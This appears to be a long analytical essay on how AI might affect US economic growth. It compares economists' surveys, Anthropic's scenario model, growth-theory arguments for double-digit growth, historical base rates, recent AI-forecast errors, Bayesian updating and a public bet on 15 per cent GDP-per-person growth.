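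Arnon says that his figures leave out new products, new kinds of work and any effect of AI on innovation. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* criticizes Acemoglu's calculation mainly for the same omission, arguing that even a modest change in how scientists work, such as heavier use of computing in more fields, could double productivity growth. No estimate comparable to the task ratings supports this claim. Still, the omission matters more for AI than it would have for most inventions, because AI's best-known successes now include research.

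RAND, an American research organisation, ran one growth model from 2025 to 2045 under two conditions, changing only its assumption about future AI. In "Tool World" AI only ever assists people, and in "Agent World" it acts on its own and may reach AGI and beyond. The modelled economy grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average in Agent World, and by 2045 it was three times larger than in Tool World. The study assumes that researchers solve the safety problems autonomous AI would bring.

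### What economists expect if AI improves

Karger and colleagues asked people to forecast growth under specified speeds of AI progress, so that each forecast had a stated assumption about AI. The survey, by the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities, ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (about half from AI companies and half from policy institutes), 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public.

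Respondents read descriptions of three possible states of AI in 2030. With slow progress, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. With moderate progress, it can do almost all of those that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people. With rapid progress, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and automated researchers finish years of work in months or days. The descriptions concern what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as a person, and respondents had to judge for themselves how soon firms would use it.

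Economists on average gave slow progress a 39 per cent chance, moderate progress 47 per cent and rapid progress 14 per cent. Superforecasters gave rapid progress a 13 per cent chance, and the public gave it 18 per cent. The table gives each group's median forecast of annual American GDP growth in per cent, first across all scenarios and then assuming rapid progress.

| | All things considered, 2025–29 | Rapid progress, 2025–29 | All things considered, 2045–49 | Rapid progress, 2045–49 |
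|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Public | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

Government agencies and private forecasters typically project growth of 2.0 per cent for the next few years and 1.7 per cent for the long run. The economists' forecasts are higher by about half a percentage point at first and 0.8 points later. If AI progress is slow, their median forecast for 2025–29 is also 2.0 per cent. The typical near-term baseline is therefore in effect a forecast for slow AI progress, though official forecasters may have other reasons for that figure.

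The economists' forecasts are also consistent with each other. Weighting their medians for the three scenarios (2.0, 2.6 and 3.3 per cent) by the scenarios' probabilities gives 2.5 per cent, so their central forecast does not leave out a small chance of an enormous boom, as a median can. They think even AI that surpasses people at most tasks would add only about a percentage point to growth.

Part of the explanation is that they expect fewer people to work. Under rapid progress, the median economist expects output per hour to grow by 4.0 per cent a year around 2050, faster than in the internet boom, but the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from about 62 per cent to 55. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's shorter account of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists also pointed to the decades that passed before electricity and computers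 raised productivity, and to shortages of power and chips. Some doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, since none has. The fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 stressed breakthroughs in science, the one channel that the task-based calculation leaves out.

The economists were very uncertain about their median forecasts. Under rapid AI progress, their typical 80 per cent confidence range for annual growth in 2045–49 runs from 1 to 7 per cent.

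Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and 147 finished the survey, which took eight hours on average. Economists who will spend eight hours on AI forecasts may not be typical, although adjusting the sample for experience and region made little difference. The survey page also showed past growth rates prominently, which may have pulled the answers towards them. AI has also advanced since February. Respondents to a separate panel in February already gave rapid progress a higher chance than the survey's respondents did, though the two groups' economic forecasts hardly differed.

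### Do forecasters disagree about AI or about economics?

Karger and colleagues tested Cunningham's claim by splitting the variation in the economists' growth forecasts for 2025–29 into three parts. About 84 per cent of it was each economist's own uncertainty. Another 16.1 per cent came from disagreement about what growth would be given a particular level of AI, and 0.3 per cent from disagreement about how likely each level was. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about the effects of AI, and much less about its progress.

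Disagreement about AI leads to little disagreement about growth among these economists because the median economist expects AI to have little effect on growth, so the result is a weaker refutation than it looks. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a chance of about 7 per cent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 per cent or more. Moving 13 points of probability from slow to rapid progress changes the overall growth forecast by less than 0.2 of a point, because growth differs by only 1.3 points between the two. If rapid progress meant growth of 15 per cent a year, the same shift would change the forecast by 1.7 points.

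The two findings also describe different groups. Cunningham compared published forecasts, including those from people at AI companies who expect an explosion in growth. The survey compared economists with one another, and its top scenario may describe less capable AI than the boldest forecasters expect. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that two people who both chose "rapid" may have pictured different AI systems. The survey is therefore good evidence that improving AI would not by itself make economists forecast explosive growth, but weaker evidence about why economists and AI companies disagree.

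### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, has built the task-based calculation into a larger model. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), by Korinek, Charles Jones (whose growth accounting is discussed above) and colleagues, assumes that AI takes over a growing share of cognitive work between 2026 and 2030. It models the effects on output, wages and unemployment under three paths for AI. The shares of work in the table come from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

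| Scenario | Share of all tasks AI does in 2030 | GDP in 2030 compared with no AI | Unemployment in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 1.6% higher | little changed |
| Substantial | 12% | 8.3% higher | 4.6% |
| Extreme | nearly a third | 32% higher | nearly 12% |

In the extreme scenario, GDP is growing by 15 per cent a year by 2030. Workers' share of national income falls from 60 to 45 per cent, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The Anthropic team asked 10,980 American adults how capable and widely used AI would become. With the median answers as inputs, the model produced a result close to the substantial scenario.

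Korinek and colleagues write that the scenarios are not predictions and attach no probabilities to them, so they are projections in the strict sense. Readers have already treated one as a forecast. In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a meeting of the IMF and World Bank that the company's economic models showed American output rising from $30 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030. This roughly matches the extreme scenario: $30 trillion growing at 2 per cent for five years and then raised by 32 per cent comes to $43.7 trillion. The News International wrote in the full headline of *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* (2026) that an Anthropic model "forecasts" this.

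Clark added that growth on this scale would require new industries and inventions, but very little of the extra output in the model comes from them. Faster discovery of ideas raises labour productivity by well under 1 per cent in all three scenarios, because research still depends on physical work that the model doesn't automate. The model also leaves out robotics and some of the ways in which better AI could speed up further AI development, so Korinek and colleagues call the innovation effects a likely lower bound.

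Future inventions still matter in the extreme scenario, but as an input to the model. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* says AI that improves itself would probably be behind such a future. The model represents that self-improvement only by assuming that AI will do nearly a third of all work by 2030. It can calculate the economic consequences, but it can't test whether the assumption is realistic.

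### How automation could produce double-digit growth

Several people in the AI industry expect growth of this kind. The economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas collect examples in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to 10 to 15 per cent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his essay *Situational Awareness* that growth could reach 30 per cent a year or more in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for an economy that doubles during the 2030s, perhaps repeatedly, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100 per cent a year.

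Moll and Imas accept the theory behind these numbers, which needs only a modified version of Solow's growth model. Capital grows at a rate that depends on how much of its output a country invests, how much output each unit of capital yields, and how fast capital wears out:

growth of capital = investment rate × (output ÷ capital) − depreciation

Suppose a country invests 20 per cent of its output, owns capital worth three years' output and loses 5 per cent of that capital to wear each year. Its capital grows by 0.20 ÷ 3 − 0.05, or about 1.7 per cent a year. Investing more can't raise the country's growth for long, because with a limited number of workers each extra machine adds less output than the one before.

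If machines can also do the workers' jobs, labour no longer limits output, and a country that doubles its machines doubles its output. The 1972 World3 model included the same assumption about industry. If AI and robots produce output worth their own cost each year, and the country still invests 20 per cent of its output while 5 per cent of its capital wears out, output grows by 15 per cent a year, which is Amodei's upper figure. If the country invests 35 per cent, output grows by 30 per cent a year, which is Aschenbrenner's figure.

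Automated research would push growth higher still. A single improvement in technology raises output once in an ordinary economy, but in a fully automated one it raises the growth rate, because each machine yields more output. If better designs doubled the yield from 1 to 2, the growth rate in the first example would go from 15 to 35 per cent. AI researchers would keep improving the designs, and the growing economy could pay for more of them, whereas the number of human researchers ultimately depends on population. Karger and colleagues cite a review by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek of models in which this feedback makes growth accelerate without limit. They also cite Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labour.

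Korinek co-authored both the review and the Anthropic model, in which research adds almost nothing by 2030. The two are compatible because the review covers what happens once machines can do everything, while the model estimates what happens in four years if they can do only part of the mental work.

### Five conditions for a boom

Moll and Imas write that the explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way, but they think growth above 10 per cent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and have bet money on a related claim. They consider 4 to 5 per cent a reasonable baseline for growth.

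One suggestion is to think about levels of income before growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 per cent a year. One that grows by 16.6 per cent a year is ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30. A forecaster who would hesitate to predict a hundredfold rise in 30 years should also hesitate to predict 16.6 per cent growth over that period, although this is a check on intuition and not evidence that such a rise can't happen.

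Their main argument is that double-digit growth needs five conditions to hold at once. The first is fast automation across the whole economy. The evidence on this condition supports their argument, since Carollo and colleagues report that most American firms either don't use AI or don't use it very intensively.

People must also keep spending heavily on what machines make. Moll and Imas expect money to move towards whatever AI can't supply, such as untidy jobs that are hard to automate, services that people want from another person, and goods that need scarce materials. How much this matters depends on how easily one kind of work can replace another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5, which means that when some tasks become cheaper, their share of total spending falls. Suppose that a fraction *f* of today's work became free,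 and everyone who did it moved at once to the remaining work. With an elasticity of 0.5, output would rise to 1/(1 − *f*)² times its old level.

| Share of today's work that becomes free | Output multiplies by | Extra growth a year if this takes 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 1.4% |
| 30% | 2 | 4.9% |
| 50% | 4 | 9.7% |
| 90% | 100 | 36% |

In this calculation, the work that AI has not automated severely limits growth, but the limit rises steeply as automation spreads. AI would have to make more than half of all work free within 15 years to add 10 percentage points to growth, and the extra growth would end when automation stopped. The calculation also overstates AI's effect, because it assumes that the machines cost nothing and that nobody spends time unemployed. But an elasticity nearer to 1 would raise every figure in the table, and Korinek and colleagues note that published estimates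 range from below 1 to above it.

The third condition is that somebody buys the output and that firms invest to produce it. If wages fall behind as fast as in Anthropic's extreme scenario, ordinary households will have a smaller share of income to spend. Korinek and colleagues leave this effect out of their model, so their 15 per cent figure assumes that the third condition holds. The fourth condition is that AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.

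The last condition is that AI automates research and makes technology improve explosively. Moll and Imas say all five conditions must hold, but Anthropic's extreme scenario reaches 15 per cent growth with almost no help from research. So this condition isn't needed for a few years of double-digit growth, although it may be needed for decades of it. The list is better at explaining why a boom would be hard to sustain than at showing that one can't start.

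They also suggest that people at AI companies generalise to the rest of the economy from their own surroundings, where AI has changed everything. Even if they do, that doesn't show whether they are right, and economists could make the opposite mistake by generalising from past growth.

Moll and Imas are less sceptical than the dispute can make them sound. Their baseline of 4 to 5 per cent is higher than the 3.3 to 3.5 per cent that the median economist in the survey expected even if AI surpassed people at most tasks. They say their uncertainty is enormous and that they aren't making a forecast. But if growth did reach 4.7 per cent for 15 years, the US economy would rise far above its 150-year trend, and the task-based forecasts would be several times too low.

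### Measured effects so far

Economists can't yet settle much of this from the national accounts. Carollo and colleagues, in work they mostly finished in June 2026, found the clearest effects in spending and prices. Investment in data centres has surged, and the prices of memory chips and other parts have risen enough to raise overall inflation. Companies that produce AI models now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output.

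Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that spending on data centres and their equipment is about 2.5 per cent of GDP, or $840 billion a year. By the third quarter of 2026, he estimates, spending above its earlier trend was worth 1.3 per cent of GDP, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to American output. In a simulation with the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, the building boom raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, or about 0.6 per cent when the accompanying rise in share prices is included. If both reversed, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the following year.

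These effects of spending on AI provide little evidence of what AI does for productivity. Furman left productivity out of the simulation, and calls the signs of a gain so far "debatable and not large". Other private investment has fallen from 16.8 per cent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 per cent, as interest rates rose and builders put up fewer factories and offices.

The evidence on jobs is also mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to others. Karger and colleagues cite this result alongside a Danish study that found a similar fall among young workers but no link to whether their employers had adopted AI, so something else may explain part of the fall.

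Nearly all of these forecasts are consistent with small effects in 2026. Arnon expected AI to add less than a tenth of a percentage point to productivity growth this year, far too little to detect in figures that swing by a point or more from year to year. Anthropic's scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so even the extreme one predicts little that statisticians could have measured by now. The current data count against only the forecasts that had growth already taking off.

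## How far the past record applies to AI

The national accounts can't yet show whether AI will change growth, so people on both sides argue from history. They choose different reference classes, the forecasters' term for the past cases a new case is compared with. People who compare AI with electricity and the computer expect growth to stay near its trend, as it did while those two spread, while people who compare it with the Industrial Revolution expect a jump.

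In a model by Jones and Tonetti, machines gradually take over the tasks of making goods and finding new ideas. Its growth forecast depends on which part of the past is used as a guide. If automation spreads as it has through American private business as a whole, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where automation has been fast, growth accelerates until income becomes infinite around 2060.

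### Why the trend might hold

None of the nine great inventions on Jones's list, from electric light to the internet, visibly changed American growth, but a tenth still could. A rule of thumb from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance by adding one to the number of past successes and dividing by the number of cases plus two, which gives 1 in 11, or 9 per cent. But vacuum tubes, transistors, semiconductors, personal computers and the internet are arguably one long invention. Counting them as one leaves five cases and raises the chance to 1 in 7, or 14 per cent.

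Those figures give the chance of a change at any time. Electricity and computers each took about fifty years to change the economy, according to Jones's slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. If a change were equally likely to begin at any point in the next fifty years, the chance of it beginning in the next 15 would be three-tenths of those figures, or 3 to 4 per cent. The calculation is crude, but it shows that a record without exceptions is compatible with a chance of a few per cent.

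Jones explains the record by "weak links". The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had become brittle in the cold, and the quality of its other parts made no difference. In many kinds of production, every step is similarly necessary, so the steps that machines can't do hold back the ones they can. On Jones's figures, the share of output that goes to owners of information technology has stayed between about 3 and 4.5 per cent since 1985, because falling prices have offset the growing use of computers.

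Weak links also help explain why technologies that forecasters name in advance often have smaller effects than predicted. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of today's AI, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than then, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of the job. Planners in 1963 made a similar mistake about nuclear power.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey 2026) attributes most of the dispute to weak links, which economists treat as a serious constraint. In the main run of Jones and Tonetti's model, output is only 4 per cent above its old trend by 2040. The weak-links argument is persuasive for the next decade or so, but it depends on machines remaining unable to do important tasks. Jones himself expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990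 and 2020.

Forecasts of acceleration have a poor record too. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904 from the doubling time of coal extraction. He later predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or sooner. Growth has not accelerated like that. The 1960 forecast of infinite population in November 2026 also failed.

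### Why it might not

Forecasts that allowed for little beyond known methods mostly did badly, from Hansen's on new industries to the Global 2000 Report's on food prices. But this record counts against only some of today's cautious forecasts. Acemoglu's estimate for AI is open to the same criticism because it covers the tasks that AI of about 2023 could do, whereas a forecast of 2 per cent growth already assumes a stream of unknown inventions.

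The better argument against the 2 per cent forecast is that the trend had a beginning. American income per person was about $3,000 in 1870. If it had grown at 2 per cent for the previous two centuries, it would have been less than $60 a year in 1670, which is too little to live on. Growth must therefore have been much slower before the nineteenth century, and a forecast that extended that slower trend would have been wrong, so the method has failed at least once. The models of regime change discussed above are attempts to estimate the yearly probability of another such change, based on little evidence.

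AI also differs from most earlier technologies because it might automate invention itself, though the difference is partly one of degree. In a passage quoted by Conversable Economist, Jones observes that many earlier inventions automated some research work through better instruments and equipment, and growth stayed at 2 per cent. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* Jones notes that people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. No invention since 1870 has ended research's dependence on the number of trained people, but AI would do so if it took over those decisions as well.

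The recent results in mathematics are good evidence that AI can do some of this work. They are weaker evidence about research in general, because mathematics has unusually few steps that can hold up the rest. A proof needs no laboratory, patients or factory, and a computer can check it, whereas a new drug has to go through trials and a new battery needs a production line. So automated invention is a good reason to doubt that electricity is the right comparison for AI, but we can't infer from it how large any jump in growth would be or how soon it would come.

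### Is AI an unknown unknown?

One objection to this comparison is that AI already exists. Hansen couldn't name the industries that would follow the car, whereas a forecaster in 2026 can name AI, use it and look up what firms pay for it. On this view, the failures of forecasters who could not foresee the transistor are irrelevant.

The objection is right that forecasters already know about AI, whereas those in 1870 could not have known about the transistor. But knowing about a technology helps less than one might expect. The forecasters of 1995 knew about computers and the web and still missed the boom, because they didn't know what companies would do with them, or when.

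It is also unclear what AI will become. Two people who follow the subject closely gave different forecasts in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a podcast conversation recorded in November 2026 (Patel, 2026). Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, one that would produce AI more competent than any human expert, at about 20 per cent, and Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50 per cent. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They had seen the same evidence and agreed on much else, so more detailed knowledge of current systems might not resolve their disagreement. Fisher and Severini make the same point about AGI, which nobody has built and whose properties nobody can infer from today's models.

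AI's inventions are even harder to forecast. If AI speeds up research, much of its effect on growth will come from products and methods that nobody has thought of. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that people could be more certain that technology would pass beyond human understanding than about how it would do so. He wrote that the process "cannot yet be predicted", and he thought this did not matter. This is again trend extrapolation, which can be a sensible way to forecast a total. But Vinge was extending a trend in computing power, and a growth forecaster also has to know how much output each advance in computing will bring, which has so far been surprisingly little.

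### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

Recent forecasts of AI progress have been too cautious. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts from early 2025 onwards, including his own, with what had happened by October 2026. He was already an optimist, having argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
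|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, as measured by the evaluation group METR | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed in April 2026 |
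| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while the leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever these leaders promised in six months took between six and 18 months. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes an unusually fast take-off, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. On other measures,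 progress has been 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the scenario.

Todd's explanation for his own errors also fits the productivity forecasts of the 1990s. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd says he had corrected his mistakes by the end of 2025, but he could still make the opposite error and forecast too much progress, as the productivity forecasters did once they had raised their forecasts to match the internet boom.

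His scoring has limits. He chose the questions and marked his own answers, and most of the measures depend on the same underlying progress in AI, so they are closer to one surprise than to six. He also shared the researchers' largest miss, on mathematics, having given that result a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. The record also looks different in another sample. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small unsigned website that tracks the loudest public predictions, had settled five by August 2026 and counted only one as correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four misses include Hinton's prediction about radiologists and the prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The two samples are compatible, because bold claims with early dates can fail while the typical forecast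 is still too low.

None of this is yet evidence that GDP forecasts are too low. Most of the same forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by now, and it has had none. AI improved much faster than they expected, but growth did not take off. If anything, this is mild evidence that progress in AI takes a long time to affect output.

A hundred billion dollars in revenue is impressive for two companies, but it is about a third of one per cent of American GDP, which is roughly $30 trillion, and some of it comes from customers abroad or replaces other spending. Test scores are further removed from GDP, because industries don't sell answers to benchmark questions like those in FrontierMath. The scores would be evidence about growth if studies showed that the industries that use AI most were producing much more as a result, but those done so far have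 found only small effects on productivity.

### From a starting chance to a current one

A forecaster can use the long record to set a starting probability, then update it in light of the recent surprises. Suppose the past alone suggests a 2 per cent chance that, within the next 15 years, growth in output per person will rise above 5 per cent a year and stay there for some time. Suppose also that AI progress like today's is ten times more likely if such a boom is coming than if it isn't. The chance of a boom then rises to about 17 per cent.

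Now imagine 1,000 worlds. A boom is coming in 20 of them, and for simplicity say that all 20 show progress like today's. In the other 980 only a tenth do, which makes 98. We are in one of those 118 worlds, and a boom follows in 20 of them, so the chance is 17 per cent. The general rule, which statisticians call Bayes' rule, works with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × how many times likelier the evidence is if a boom is coming

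The table applies it to other starting points and other strengths of evidence.

| Chance from the past alone | Evidence 3 times likelier | 10 times likelier | 30 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1% | 3% | 8% |
| 1% | 3% | 9% | 23% |
| 2% | 6% | 17% | 38% |
| 5% | 14% | 34% | 61% |
| 7% | 18% | 43% | 69% |

Both inputs, the starting chance of a boom and the strength of the evidence, are illustrative, and nobody has measured either. The top and bottom rows use the starting chances that the two ways of counting past regimes give over 15 years, at 0.02 and 0.5 per cent a year. A forecaster who thinks the true starting chance lies between those two, and that the evidence is ten times more likely if a boom is coming than if it isn't, can defend any probability of a boom from 3 to 43 per cent.

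People disagree about the starting probability at least as much as about the evidence. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts for the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in a single year before 2100. The median answer was 5 per cent among superforecasters and 25 per cent among AI experts. The institute then had them read each other's arguments and paid them for predicting the other group's answers. The experts' median stayed at 25 per cent, and the superforecasters' fell to 2.5 per cent. In a follow-up, 22 people who disagreed spent between 20 and 80 hours on each other's reasoning, and their views still didn't converge.

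The essay concludes that the arguments on both sides are weak, so people mostly keep the beliefs they started with. That makes sense, because an argument that is about as likely to be available whether or not a boom is coming should hardly move anyone. Even strong evidence wouldn't produce agreement quickly. If both groups had accepted evidence that multiplied the odds of a boom by ten, the superforecasters' probability would have risen from 2.5 to 20 per cent and the experts' from 25 to 77.

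The factor of ten can be disputed in both directions, because it depends on how often such impressive AI would appear without a boom following. A sceptic can cite the computer, argue that impressive technology usually arrives without a boom, and put the factor at 3 or less. Someone who thinks automated research is what matters will reply that no earlier computer solved famous open problems, and choose 30.

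A forecaster can also easily count the same evidence more than once. Giving a factor of ten to the test scores, another to the revenue and another to the mathematics would raise the chance from 2 per cent to 95, although all three have the same cause, faster progress in AI. The starting chance should likewise come from the record before AI. Someone who raises it because AI seems special, and then multiplies by ten for the same reason, has counted AI twice.

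### A bet on 15 per cent

Some of the people who disagree about whether AI will bring explosive growth have bet money on it. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms, which were agreed on the social network X in August. Benjamin Moll, the economist who wrote with Imas against double-digit growth, has staked $40,000 against $10,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill. Andrew Ho has made two bets, staking $100,000 against $25,000 from Samuel Albanie and the same against Tom Cohen. In total, the bets put $60,000 on fast growth and $240,000 against it.

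MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, official American real GDP per person is at least 15 per cent above its previous peak, meaning the highest level in any quarter at least a year earlier. Measuring from the peak prevents a rebound from a slump from counting. If output per person fell by 10 per cent and then rose by 16, it would be only 4 per cent above where it began. The population figure has to count only humans, in case statisticians ever include AI systems. If a release shows growth between 14.5 and 15.5 per cent, the parties wait for the government's third estimate.

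The odds are four to one, which the document translates into a 20 per cent chance of fast growth. That is the break-even point, where someone who risks $1 to win $4 expects neither to gain nor to lose. It is not a forecast that either side holds. MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen presumably think the chance is higher, and Moll and Ho think it is lower, perhaps by a great deal. Money may also be worth less to the winners if everyone is suddenly much richer. If a dollar were worth half as much in a boom, the fast-growth side would need a chance of one in three to break even. (MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks, so for this stake the effect could run either way.)

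A 20 per cent probability is high compared with those in the table above. Growth of 15 per cent by 2033 is a much more extreme event than growth above 5 per cent by 2041. To raise the probability of even the milder event from 2 to 20 per cent, a forecaster would need evidence more than twelve times as likely if a boom is coming as if one is not.

The bet is a poor test of more moderate claims. If output per person grew by 10 per cent a year for seven years, it would nearly double, and Moll's side would still win. His side would also win if growth rose to the 4 to 5 per cent that he and Imas consider reasonable, more than twice the historical trend. Anthropic's extreme scenario, in which GDP is growing by 15 per cent a year by 2030, might also narrowly fail the test, because growth per person is lower than total growth when the population is rising.

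The parties have put nothing in escrow and rely on one another's reputations. The stakes rise with consumer prices, and the bet may also have grown since August. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), a second-hand account from November, reports that Moll is risking $80,000 to win $20,000, with Patel on MacAskill's side and Robin Hanson on Moll's. If fast growth comes, the bet settles as soon as a qualifying figure appears. Otherwise Moll's side has to wait for the first estimate of output in the last quarter of 2033, due early in 2034.
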